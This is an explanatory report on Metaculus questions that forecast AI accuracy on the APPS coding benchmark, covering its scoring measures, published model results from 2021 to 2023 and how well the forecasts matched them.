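# Metaculus forecasts of AI accuracy on the APPS coding benchmark

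## What did Metaculus ask about APPS?

APPS, the Automated Programming Progress Standard, is a collection of 10,000 programming problems that researchers use to measure how well AI models write code. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced it in May 2021 in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. A model gets a problem in ordinary English and writes a Python program to solve it. A computer then runs the program on a set of inputs and checks its outputs against the correct ones.

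Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and receive scores for accuracy. Three of its questions depend on APPS. In one, forecasters estimate the best score from 2022 to 2025 on the easiest problems. In another, they estimate when a model will solve more than 80% of the hardest problems. In the third, they estimate the date of the first general AI, which must meet four conditions, including a score of 90% on the middle level of APPS.

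There are several ways to compute "accuracy" from the same set of programs, and the results can differ widely. Whether the forecasters did well therefore depends on which published scores count.

### The problems

Hendrycks and colleagues took the problems from seven websites where programmers practise or compete: AtCoder, CodeChef, Codeforces, Codewars, HackerRank, Kattis and LeetCode. The average problem statement is 293 words long. Of the 10,000 problems, 5,000 are for training models and 5,000 are for testing them. The test problems have an average of 21.2 test cases, each made up of one input and its correct output, though some problems have only two.

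Each website has its own difficulty scale, and Hendrycks and colleagues converted these scales into three levels. On Kattis, for instance, problems rated below 3 are introductory, those rated 3 to 5 are interview level, and those rated above 5 are competition level.

Most programmers with a year or two of experience can solve introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, without a complicated algorithm. The test half of APPS has 1,000 of these problems.

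The test half of APPS has 3,000 interview problems, which resemble the questions companies ask applicants for programming jobs. One example is to compute a scientist's h-index, a measure of their output. The program receives a list of citation counts, one per paper, and has to find the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. For the list 3, 0, 6, 1, 4, the answer is 3.

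Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the competition level by naming contests instead of giving a sample problem. The contests are the USA Computing Olympiad, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the ACM collegiate contests. The test half has 1,000 competition problems, which leaves 361 for training. They also print a problem without stating its level, and it gives some idea of what the harder material demands. The task is to count pairs of number lists of equal length, where the first list never falls, the second never rises, and no entry in the first exceeds the corresponding entry in the second. Trying every pair would take far too long. Writing the second list backwards after the first turns each pair into a single list that never falls, and a short formula gives the number of such lists. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote a plausible-looking program for this problem,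 but it passed none of the tests.

### Several scores for the same programs

The APPS paper defines two measures. The test case average gives credit for partly correct programs. For each problem, take the share of test cases that the model's program passes, then average over the problems. With $P$ problems, and $s_p$ for the share passed on problem $p$, that is

$$\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_P}{P}$$

Strict accuracy gives no such credit. It is the share of problems for which the program passes every test case, so a problem counts only if $s_p$ is exactly 1, and a single failed test brings its contribution to zero:

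$$\frac{\text{number of problems with } s_p=1}{P}$$

Hendrycks and colleagues expected strict accuracy to become the only measure worth reporting once models were good enough.

Both formulas assume one program per problem. Strict accuracy under that rule goes by the name of top-1 accuracy, or pass@1. A model can also write many programs for each problem, and pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k programs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI used this measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the code-writing model Codex. To estimate it for one problem, they generate $n$ programs, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

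$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. For $k=1$, the formula reduces to $c/n$, the share of correct programs. On introductory problems, Codex's score rose from about 4% with $k=1$ to 25% with $k=1000$.

That 25% is of no use outside a laboratory, because picking the right program out of a thousand requires the answer key. Chen, Tworek and colleagues note that APPS problem statements include three examples of inputs and outputs. In a compromise called filtering, a system writes many programs, discards those that fail the examples and submits one of the rest. Filtering therefore allows only one submission per problem, like top-1 accuracy, even though the system writes many programs, as in pass@k.

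A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model writes three programs for each of four problems, and each problem has ten hidden test cases. Filtering means submitting the first program that passes the examples in the problem statement.

| Problem | Tests passed by 1st program | By 2nd | By 3rd | Submission after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 5 | 1st |
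| B | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2nd |
| C | 6 | 9 | 10 | 2nd |
| D | 0 | 4 | 2 | none |

Counting only the first program for each problem, the model solves only A, so its top-1 strict accuracy is 25%. Its test case average for those programs is 24 out of 40, or 60%. With filtering, the model also solves B, which raises strict accuracy to 50%. It still fails C, because filtering selects the second program, which passes the examples but fails one hidden test, instead of the correct third program. Pass@3 is 75%, because A, B and C each have at least one correct program.

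### Where models stood in 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's much larger GPT-3, and GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained GPT-2 and GPT-Neo further on the APPS training problems before testing them, but gave GPT-3 only a couple of worked examples in its instructions. The scores below are percentages, based on one program per problem.

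| Model | Test case average, introductory | Strict accuracy, introductory | Strict, interview | Strict, competition | Strict, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 5.64 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 7.40 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 14.68 | 3.90 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

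GPT-Neo solved 56 of the 5,000 test problems, 39 of them introductory, and GPT-3 solved three. No model solved a single competition problem.

A different figure from the paper spread most widely. In the final version, Hendrycks and colleagues write that the strongest model, GPT-Neo, passes "almost 20%" of the test cases on introductory problems. That figure is an average across test cases, using the best of five programs for each problem. The first version gave "almost 15%", the figure for a single program. The final version's abstract gives the 20% without mentioning the five attempts, so a reader could easily conclude that GPT-Neo solved a fifth of the introductory problems. Its strict accuracy on them was 3.9% with one program and, according to the appendix, 5.5% with the best of five. On competition problems, its strict accuracy was zero even with five attempts.

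### How Metaculus turns forecasts into answers

People who forecast a date or a quantity on Metaculus enter a probability distribution rather than a single best guess. Metaculus combines these distributions into a community prediction, giving more weight to recent forecasts, and displays its median and its 25th and 75th percentiles. The community prediction gives a 50% chance that the answer falls between those two percentiles.

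Each question has a title and resolution criteria, which define what counts as an answer. Once the event happens or the date passes, Metaculus records an official answer, called the resolution, and scores forecasters against it. One score compares a forecast with an uninformed guess, and another compares it with other users' forecasts. Both scores treat the resolution as correct, so if Metaculus resolves a question using a benchmark result that other people would not have counted, the forecasters' scores change too.

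### The three questions

Metaculus numbers its questions, and the numbers are a convenient way to tell these three apart.

| Question | Opened | APPS level | What the score has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5121 | August 2020 | Interview | At least 90% top-1 strict accuracy, as one of four conditions |
| 7398 | 18 June 2021 | Competition | Over 80% on the first try |
| 12268 | 20 August 2022 | Introductory | No threshold: forecasters estimate the best top-1 accuracy |

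Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80%* (2021), question 7398, is about competition-level coding problems, which the AI has to solve "on its first try". It came four weeks after the benchmark and stays open until 20 June 2081. The title does not mention APPS, but the question's author made the connection in a LessWrong comment under the post *AI-Based Code Generation Using GPT-J-6B*. The author wanted to ask when people expected the benchmark "to be solved", and took that to mean more than 80% strict accuracy on the competition problems. The same comment calls the early results encouraging and says that GPT-Neo passed nearly 20% of test cases with five attempts. That figure comes from the easiest level and the most lenient way of scoring, so it is a poor match for this question. On the measure that 7398 uses, the starting point was 0 problems out of 1,000, and a model needs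 801.

"On its first try" plainly excludes pass@k with a large k, but it is much less clear whether it excludes filtering. Suppose a system writes a thousand programs, checks them against the examples in the problem statement and submits one. That could count as one try, because the system made one submission, or as a thousand, because it wrote a thousand programs.

Fourteen months later, Metaculus asked question 12268, *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark* (2022), which covers the introductory problems and the years 2022 to 2025. The question groups several forecasts, which Metaculus resolves and scores separately. For one of them, Metaculus gives a median of 42.5, a middle half of 32.9 to 54.6 and a final result of 54.5. Forecasting closed on 29 September 2025, with resolution due at the end of that year. Only 43 people took part, and single parts drew fewer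 than ten. The wording is more exact than in 7398, because "top-1" is a term from the APPS paper. But "state-of-the-art" is difficult to apply, because somebody has to find the highest published score and decide whether it was obtained in a comparable way.

Question 5121 is older than APPS and covers much more than coding. The forecasting site Manifold has a copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, with the same title and criteria taken from Metaculus. A single AI system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to unmask it, assemble a model Ferrari from instructions when given a suitable robot body, and average 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many fields. It also needs top-1 strict accuracy of "at least 90.0%" on the interview problems in APPS, which is 2,700 of the 3,000. The larger GPT-2 had solved 21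 of them, the most of any model in the 2021 results.

The criteria distinguish top-1 accuracy from top-k accuracy, where a model produces k outputs and the best one is selected. Filtering falls between these two categories too, because it selects from many outputs but does so without using the hidden tests, which determine the best output in the APPS paper.

Any of three things would resolve question 5121: a public demonstration that meets all four conditions, a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system could meet them, or a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. Metaculus could therefore resolve the question without anyone publishing an APPS score of 90%.

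Question 5121 opened in August 2020, nine months before APPS existed, so the APPS condition cannot have been there from the start. The exam-style question set, also by Hendrycks and colleagues, dates from September 2020, and the Ferrari condition refers to a "circa-2021" kit. Somebody therefore rewrote the criteria, in May 2021 at the earliest. The text has changed again since then. Manifold's copy requires an average of 90% on the question set and at least 75% in every subject, while a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. That later copy links the Ferrari kit to a web page archived in January 2025.

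The criteria don't explain why APPS was added, but a likely reason is that it suited a more demanding definition of general AI. An older Metaculus question on general AI relied on a Turing test, a set of pronoun puzzles, a school mathematics exam and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Some forecasters objected that this was far from what people usually mean by the term. During that discussion, Matthew Barnett, who probably wrote question 5121, was seeking comments on a new question about general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that a high APPS score would indicate an ability to follow varied instructions and understand what people want, as well as programming skill.

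None of the three questions appears to have belonged to a forecasting tournament. Metaculus began its Forecasting AI Progress tournament in December 2020, and even the long-term round opened in February 2021, three months before APPS came out. Question 5121 has a tag for an essay contest connected with that tournament, which is probably why the two are associated. One part of 12268 also appears under the heading Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a contest with journalists at Vox. The heading looks like a site-wide notice from the time, since 12268 had opened more than two years earlier.

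## What have models scored on APPS since 2021?

Between May 2021 and October 2023, the share of problems that AI systems could solve with one submission each rose from 4% to at least 63% for introductory problems, and from zero to at least 15% for competition problems. Part of the rise came from better models, and the rest came from systems that write dozens or thousands of programs for each problem and then choose one. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many programs the system wrote and how many it submitted to the hidden tests.

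### Codex

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports several APPS scores for Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model that was trained on Python files from GitHub. Codex had no extra training on APPS problems. The researchers added one example input and output to each problem statement to show the model the answer format.

Codex solved 4.14% of introductory problems, 0.14% of interview problems and 0.02% of competition problems when it generated one program per problem. GPT-Neo, which unlike Codex had extra training on APPS, had done about as well. Codex's scores are probably a little low because the researchers used the same randomness setting for every experiment. More randomness makes the programs more varied, which helps when a model gets a thousand tries but hurts when it gets only one.

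Codex solved 22.78% of introductory problems, 2.64% of interview problems and 3.04% of competition problems when it submitted one program, chosen from 1,000 by filtering on the three examples. With all 1,000 programs submitted, it solved 25% of introductory problems, so on those problems filtering usually found a correct program if there was one.

Speed was a second obstacle on the harder problems. Each program had three seconds per test, and many timed out without giving a wrong answer. If those programs had counted as correct, the filtered scores would have roughly doubled, to 5.78% on interview problems and 5.25% on competition problems.

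### AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode took the same idea much further. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe a system that works in five steps:

1. A model learns from 715 gigabytes of public code in twelve programming languages, and then from past contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions.
2. For a new problem, the model writes up to a million programs. To keep them varied, it writes half in Python and half in C++, and the researchers attach random topic labels and difficulty ratings to the problem statement.
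3. The system filters the programs with the examples in the problem statement, which removes about 99% of them. For roughly one problem in ten, nothing is left.
4. A second model invents new inputs. The system runs the surviving programs on these inputs and groups together the programs that give the same outputs.
5. The system submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten.

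The fourth step doesn't require correct outputs for the invented inputs. It works because correct programs all behave alike and so tend to form large groups, unlike incorrect programs, which can be wrong in many ways.

AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants in simulated entries to ten contests on the website Codeforces, but its APPS scores come from a much simpler version. APPS lacks some of the information the full method needs, so Li and colleagues left out the grouping step and the random labels. They also used a 1-billion-parameter model instead of their largest, which has 41 billion, and trained it on the APPS training problems.

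With five submissions chosen from 50,000 programs, this version of AlphaCode solved 20.36% of introductory problems, 9.66% of interview problems and 7.75% of competition problems. Codex, with five submissions chosen from 1,000 programs, had solved 24.52%, 3.23% and 3.08%. AlphaCode did worse on the introductory problems and much better on the others, but unlike Codex, it had been trained on APPS, and it wrote fifty times as many programs. Increasing the number of programs from 1,000 to 10,000 raised AlphaCode's introductory score by 3.8 percentage points, and increasing it to 50,000 added another 2.2.

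Li and colleagues report no single-submission score for AlphaCode on APPS, so its APPS results are not top-1 accuracy, even if filtering is allowed.

### CodeRL and CodeT

In July 2022, *CodeRL* mainly improved how models write programs, and *CodeT* improved how to choose among the programs they write.

CodeRL starts from a small model with 770 million parameters. A second model, the critic, learns to predict whether a program will pass its tests, and its predictions guide the first model's training. The critic also helps on new problems. If some programs pass the example tests, the system keeps the most promising opening of each and rewrites the rest. If every program fails, the critic picks the best one, and a repair model rewrites it using the error message.

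CodeRL has a fifteenth as many parameters as Codex, but it scored higher on introductory problems (7.08%) when generating one program per problem. When it generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted one after filtering, it scored 17.17% on introductory problems, lower than Codex, but scored higher than Codex on interview problems (6.78%) and competition problems (4.88%).

CodeRL's scores with all 1,000 programs submitted were far higher, at 40.00% on introductory problems, 15.67% on interview problems and 17.90% on competition problems. Filtering therefore picked a correct program for only about a quarter of the competition problems where at least one of the 1,000 was correct. Rewriting and repair raised the thousand-attempt score on competition problems from 13.60% to 17.90%, but the single-submission score only from 4.27% to 4.88%. Oddly, CodeRL did better on competition problems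 than on interview problems when it had a thousand attempts. One possible reason is weak tests, since every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, studied how to choose among the programs a model generates. They used code-davinci-002, a later version of Codex, to write both the programs and the test cases. Their system runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. In the basic version, a group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass.

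Suppose two programs pass the same three tests, and a third program passes four. The pair scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the third program scores 1 × 4 = 4, so the system submits one of the pair. Agreement between programs can outweigh an extra test, which is useful because the model's own tests may be wrong. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs to give the tests more weight. The pair still scores higher here, with about 4.2 against 4.

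The evaluation used all 5,000 test problems, with 50 programs for each. The scores below are for one submission per problem, with one example in the problem statement to show the format.

| How the system chose the program | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice, one program written | 29.3 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Generated tests | 47.3 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Examples in the problem statement | 43.6 | 13.3 | 7.0 |
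| Examples, then generated tests | 49.6 | 16.1 | 7.9 |

Ordinary filtering with the examples in the problem statements provides most of the gain. The generated tests add 6 points on introductory problems and about 1 on competition problems. On competition problems, the generated tests used alone do worse than the examples. Chen and colleagues examined these cases and attributed the result to poor generated tests. When they removed all examples from the problem statements, the method raised the introductory score only from 27.2% to 34.6%.

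Code-davinci-002 could therefore score anywhere from 27% to 50% on introductory problems in 2022 while submitting only one program per problem. Submitting all 50 programs would have given a score of 60.9%.

### Parsel

In *Parsel*, Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested only the competition problems and reported a score of 25.5%. Their system splits each problem into smaller ones. GPT-3 first describes a solution in words. Codex turns that into an outline in which each line describes what one function (a self-contained piece of a program) should do. Codex then writes several versions of each function, and the system combines them in different ways and tests the resulting programs.

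The 25.5% score comes from eight outlines per problem with 16 versions of each function, which Zelikman and colleagues count as 128 programs. That count fairly measures how much text the models generated, but far more than 128 programs were tested. An outline with three functions allows 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations, and a problem counts as solved if any combination works. The score is therefore a form of pass@k with a very large k and isn't comparable with the score from a single submission.

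Zelikman and colleagues compare their result with an earlier best of 14.5% from Codex and AlphaCode. CodeRL's 17.90% would have been a harder comparison, although it took 1,000 programs. The outlines made a large difference. When Codex wrote whole programs directly from GPT-3's descriptions, with the same budget, it solved only 6% of a sample of 100 problems. Zelikman and colleagues do not specify whether their main experiment covered all 1,000 competition problems.

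One of the researchers, an experienced contest programmer, also wrote outlines for ten random competition-level problems from Codeforces and solved five of them within six hours. GPT-3's outlines produced solutions to two of the ten, with eight attempts at each. Better outlines would evidently have raised the score even with the same model writing the code.

### CodeChain

Le, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CodeChain*, reused pieces of programs differently. Their system asks a model for 20 programs, each divided into functions. It discards programs that fail the examples, groups similar functions from the rest, and picks the most typical function from each group. It then gives the model the problem again with these functions and asks for 20 new programs. The system can repeat this for up to five rounds.

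The main experiments used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, which on its own solved 48.00% of introductory problems, 19.42% of interview problems and 5.42% of competition problems. CodeChain raised these scores to 54.50%, 28.11% and 12.38%, more than doubling the competition score. On introductory problems, the newer model made more difference than CodeChain did. GPT-3.5 alone scored almost 19 points higher than code-davinci-002, and CodeChain added another 6.5 points.

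Le and colleagues label the 54.50% as pass@1, which fits the usual formula because it is the average accuracy of single programs from the chosen round. But by the last round GPT-3.5 may already have written 100 programs for the same problem, and the examples in the problem statement have helped determine which pieces of those programs it sees again. If "top-1" means one program written from the problem statement alone, the relevant score is 48.00%.

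Combining CodeChain with CodeT's method of choosing a program gave the best results in the paper: 62.72% on introductory problems, 32.96% on interview problems and 15.08% on competition problems. CodeT alone had brought GPT-3.5 to 61.52% on introductory problems, so CodeChain added little there. It added more on competition problems, where CodeT alone reached 9.46%.

On a separate set of problems, accuracy peaked in the fourth round and fell slightly in the fifth. Le and colleagues suspect that the programs had begun to fit the few available examples at the expense of the hidden tests.

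CodeChain also has much higher scores with GPT-4, at 71.07% on introductory problems, 55.00% on interview problems and 23.33% on competition problems. These figures cover only 20 test problems (14 introductory, three interview and three competition), which Le and colleagues took from an earlier study for comparison. With 20 programs per problem, 23.33% on three problems means 14 correct programs out of 60, and all 14 could be for the same problem. The sample was also unusual, as GPT-3.5 without CodeChain scored 30.00% on its introductory problems, compared with 48.00% on the full set.

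The small sample explains a puzzle in a later survey. Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025), in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, list the three GPT-4 scores with an overall score of 61.5%. The full test set has three interview problems for every introductory one and every competition one, which would give an overall score of

$$\frac{71.07 + 3\times 55.00 + 23.33}{5} \approx 51.9\%$$

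Weighting the scores by the 14, 3 and 3 problems in the sample gives 61.5%. For GPT-3.5, Pujar and colleagues combine an introductory score of 54.5% from the full test set with an overall score of 26.4% from the 20-problem sample. The overall score on the full set is 30.24%.

### The scores side by side

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Each date is for the paper's first version, but some results may come from later revisions. The current text of *Parsel*, for instance, discusses GPT-4, which came out three months after the paper's first version.

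| Date | System and method | Programs written per problem | Programs submitted | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Codex | 1 | 1 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| July 2021 | Codex, filtering | 1,000 | 1 | 22.78 | 2.64 | 3.04 |
| July 2021 | Codex | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25.02 | 3.70 | 3.23 |
| March 2022 | AlphaCode (1 billion), filtering | 50,000 | 5 | 20.36 | 9.66 | 7.75 |
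| July 2022 | CodeRL | 1 | 1 | 7.08 | 1.86 | 0.75 |
| July 2022 | CodeRL, rewriting and filtering | 1,000 | 1 | 17.17 | 6.78 | 4.88 |
| July 2022 | CodeRL, rewriting | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40.00 | 15.67 | 17.90 |
| July 2022 | Code-davinci-002 | 1 | 1 | 29.3 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| July 2022 | Code-davinci-002, filtering and CodeT | 50 | 1 | 49.6 | 16.1 | 7.9 |
| July 2022 | Code-davinci-002 | 50 | 50 | 60.9 | 25.4 | 14.5 |
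| December 2022 | Parsel | 128 | All combinations | – | – | 25.5 |
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 1 | 48.00 | 19.42 | 5.42 |
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5, CodeChain | Up to 120 | 1 | 54.50 | 28.11 | 12.38 |
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5, CodeChain and CodeT | Up to 120 | 1 | 62.72 | 32.96 | 15.08 |
| October 2023 | GPT-4, CodeChain (20 problems only) | Up to 120 | 1 | 71.07 | 55.00 | 23.33 |

On the full test set, the highest scores listed here are 62.72% for introductory problems and 32.96% for interview problems, both from October 2023. For competition problems, the highest is Parsel's 25.5% from December 2022, but that result may not cover the full test set and allows a huge number of attempts. The highest competition score with one submission is 15.08%, from October 2023. These are minimum figures for what AI can do on APPS, since the October 2023 scores used GPT-3.5, which is several generations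 behind current models.

### After 2023

Researchers still use APPS, usually as one of several benchmarks. Examples from 2026 are *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (April), *ARIADNE* (May) and *MAS-OPD* (September). The first leaves out two easier coding benchmarks because current models get almost everything right on them, but keeps APPS as one of its four harder ones.

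That paper uses 300 APPS problems, sampled according to difficulty, instead of all 5,000. This is enough to compare two methods on the same problems, but it only roughly measures a model's score at each difficulty level. If the sample has the same proportions as the full test set, it contains 60 competition problems. A score of 80% on 60 problems has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it couldn't show whether a model had passed the 80% threshold in question 7398.

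Leaderboards don't reliably show what models have scored on APPS. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, gives 91.2% pass@1 as the best result, but its summary list doesn't name the system, the date or the problems used. A recent model might well score that high, but the result could equally come from a small or easy sample. The list also gives a best pass@1 of 38% on competition problems and 2.64% on interview problems. The interview figure is the same as Codex's filtered score from 2021 and less than a tenth of what CodeChain achieved two years later.

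## How close were the forecasts for introductory problems?

Metaculus has recorded results for two parts of question 12268, which appear to cover 2022 and 2023. The median forecast was 4.8 percentage points too high for 2022 and 12 points too low for 2023. The recorded 2022 result is hard to justify, because by November of that year a model had scored 29.3% with a single program per problem, four times the recorded figure. If that score is used instead, the forecasts were too low in both years.

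### The recorded results

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 11.9 | 42.5 |
| Middle half | 6.5 to 19.5 | 32.9 to 54.6 |
| Recorded result | 7.08 | 54.5 |
| Error of the median | 4.8 too high | 12.0 too low |
| Baseline score | 55.1 | −1.0 |
| Peer score | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| Forecasters | 6 | 7 |

Metaculus gives no year for either set of figures, so the years in the table are inferred from the results. The 7.08% matches CodeRL's score, published in July 2022. The 54.5% matches CodeChain's score, which wasn't published until October 2023, so it can't be the answer for 2022. That figure could be the answer for 2024, but 2023 is more likely.

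The forecasts are undated. Metaculus normally displays the last community prediction before a question closes, so these were probably made shortly before closing, when forecasters had the most information.

Both results fell just inside the middle half. The 2022 result, 7.08, was about half a point above the lower end, and the 2023 result, 54.5, was a tenth of a point below the upper end. The 2022 forecast was proportionally further off, at 1.7 times the result, while the 2023 result was 1.3 times the forecast.

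The baseline score compares the community prediction with a flat forecast, which treats every answer in the allowed range as equally likely. Zero means no better than flat, and higher is better. The score depends on how much probability the forecast puts close to the eventual answer. If the allowed range was 0 to 100, a flat forecast would put 1% on each percentage point. The 2022 forecast put a quarter of its probability between 6.5 and 11.9, an average of about 4.7% per point. The result fell between those two values, so one would expect a clearly positive score.

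The −1.0 score for 2023 is odder. Between 42.5 and 54.6, the forecast gave each point an average probability of about 2.1%. The probability was probably lower at the upper edge, where the result of 54.5 fell, but it should still have been above 1%. The likely explanation is that earlier forecasts for 2023 were lower, and so further from the result. These forecasts affect the score because Metaculus averages it over the life of a question, as it described in a 2023 analysis of its AI questions. A forecast that stands for two months counts twice as much as one that stands for one month.

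Based on the peer scores, the community prediction did better on average than the participants' own forecasts. For 2023, it only matched a flat forecast, which requires no knowledge of APPS, so the typical participant probably did worse than a flat forecast.

These results come from six forecasters for 2022 and seven for 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no link between the number of forecasters and accuracy, but that tournament's questions each had 25 to 100 forecasters. Prieto suspects that adding forecasters stops helping much somewhere below 30, and notes that Manifold excludes markets with fewer than 15 traders from its calibration page. With only six or seven forecasters, one more can move the median by several points.

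### Was 7.08% the best score of 2022?

Metaculus names no source for either result, but Le and colleagues print both in the same table of pass@1 scores. The table lists code-davinci-002 between them, with 29.30%. Anyone who took the 2023 result from that table could have seen that the 2022 result was too low.

Chen and colleagues reported the 29.3% as a baseline for CodeT. They had code-davinci-002 write one program for each problem, with randomness turned off and no filtering or ranking. Their paper included the score by 23 November 2022.

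The added example of the answer format can't account for much of code-davinci-002's result, because the model solved 27.2% of the problems without any examples. Training on APPS problems didn't give it an advantage over CodeRL either, since Chen and colleagues did no such training and CodeRL's model had it.

Whoever resolved the question may have missed the 29.3% score. Chen and colleagues present it as a baseline for their own method to beat, whereas *CodeRL* presents its overall score of 2.69% as a record on APPS.

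If CodeRL's first version already included the 7.08% score, the best score was at least that high when the question opened on 20 August 2022, and it could not fall afterwards. Yet forecasters put more than a quarter of their probability below 7.08%. Some of them may have been thinking of older scores, such as Codex's 4.14% or the 5.60% that the CodeRL paper lists for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

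### The errors with other scores

The table below shows how far off each median would have been if Metaculus had accepted a different score. All scores are for one submission per problem.

| Year | Score counted | Score | Error of the median | Inside the middle half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CodeRL, one program (recorded) | 7.08 | 4.8 too high | Yes |
| 2022 | CodeRL, filtering | 17.17 | 5.3 too low | Yes |
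| 2022 | Codex, filtering | 22.78 | 10.9 too low | No |
| 2022 | Code-davinci-002, one program | 29.3 | 17.4 too low | No |
| 2022 | Code-davinci-002, filtering | 43.6 | 31.7 too low | No |
| 2022 | Code-davinci-002, filtering and CodeT | 49.6 | 37.7 too low | No |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5, one program | 48.00 | 5.5 too low | Yes |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5, CodeChain (recorded) | 54.50 | 12.0 too low | Yes |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5, CodeT | 61.52 | 19.0 too low | No |
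| 2023 | GPT-3.5, CodeChain and CodeT | 62.72 | 20.2 too low | No |
| 2023 | GPT-4, CodeChain (14 problems) | 71.07 | 28.6 too low | No |

There is a small doubt about whether all the 2023 scores were published in time to count, because Le and colleagues first posted their paper in October 2023 and revised it in March 2024.

The argument for counting filtered scores is that the system submits only one answer, without access to the hidden tests. Human programmers also try their code on the examples before submitting it. Le and colleagues label these scores pass@1 but report them in a separate table.

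The APPS paper defines top-1 accuracy as accuracy with one program per problem, and the forecasters seem to have read the question that way. Filtered Codex had reached 22.78% in July 2021, thirteen months before the question opened. Anyone who thought this score counted would have known that the answer for 2022 was at least 22.78%, but the community put only a quarter of its probability above 19.5%. It would therefore be unfair to fault the forecasters for missing 49.6%, since they don't seem to have been predicting that kind of score.

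CodeChain's 54.5% is a borderline case, because the system uses the example tests in the problem statement to decide which earlier programs to reuse. Its gains depend on that step. On a separate set of introductory problems, GPT-3.5 scored 33.5% when it wrote modular programs directly. Showing it typical examples of its own earlier programs, without first discarding those that failed the tests, lowered the score to 31.3%. Discarding the failures first raised it to 45.5%, and reusing single functions instead of whole programs raised it to 52.0%. If filtering disqualifies a score, this step seems to disqualify CodeChain's too, and the answer for 2023 would then be GPT-3.5's own 48.0%.

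GPT-4's 71.07% is the weakest candidate, because a sample of 14 problems has a margin of error of more than 20 points. However, GPT-4 alone solved 42.86% of that sample, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5. It would probably have beaten GPT-3.5 on all 1,000 problems too, so the true state of the art at the end of 2023 may have been higher than any full-set score in the table. But the question depends on published scores, so an extrapolation from 14 problems doesn't count.

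Applying the same rule to both years changes how accurate the forecasts look. If only one program per problem is allowed, with no help from tests, the best scores were 29.3% in 2022 and 48.0% in 2023, and the median forecasts were too low by 17.4 and 5.5 points. If any method is allowed as long as it ends in one submission, the best full-set scores were 49.6% and 62.72%, and the medians were too low by 37.7 and 20.2 points. Under this looser rule, the best score of 2022 was already higher than the median forecast for 2023.

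The forecasters look too cautious in both years, and much more so in 2022. The mixed record on Metaculus depends on the 7.08% figure. Keeping that figure would require a rule that allows CodeChain's repeated attempts in 2023 but excludes a plain single attempt by code-davinci-002 in 2022.

The forecasters may not have taken 7.08% seriously. Their median forecast of 42.5% for 2023 would have meant a sixfold rise from that figure within a year, but only a modest rise from 29.3%, which they may have already seen.

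### The later years

On 25 March 2025, Metaculus displayed an estimate of 91.6% for the question without specifying a year. The estimate was most likely for the 2025 part, since the earlier years were over. In June 2026, almost six months after the last result was due, Metaculus still listed the question as waiting to be resolved.

This forecast would be off by 0.4 points if judged against the unattributed 91.2% on the leaderboard site Wizwand, but 29 points too high if judged against CodeChain's 62.72%. The larger error would be weak evidence about AI, because it would mostly reflect how few researchers still run new models on all of APPS.

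Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), a similar group of forecasts about competition mathematics problems, was also delayed. Its results were due by 29 August 2025 but were still pending in October.

### Forecasts of other benchmarks

Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks before. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a tournament of 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and Prieto examined the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not consistently too high or too low, but they were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. The APPS forecasts fit this pattern if code-davinci-002's score counts for 2022. On the recorded results, one forecast was too high and the other too low, so they don't fit.

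In Prieto's analysis, about 30% of the tournament's forecasts did no better than a flat forecast at closing time, so a score near zero, such as the −1.0, was not unusual. Metaculus reached a more favorable conclusion from 88 AI questions with numerical answers, some from the same tournament. It used a different measure, the average squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and the result, on which lower is better. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat forecast. This measure penalizes overconfidence less than the logarithmic score Prieto used.

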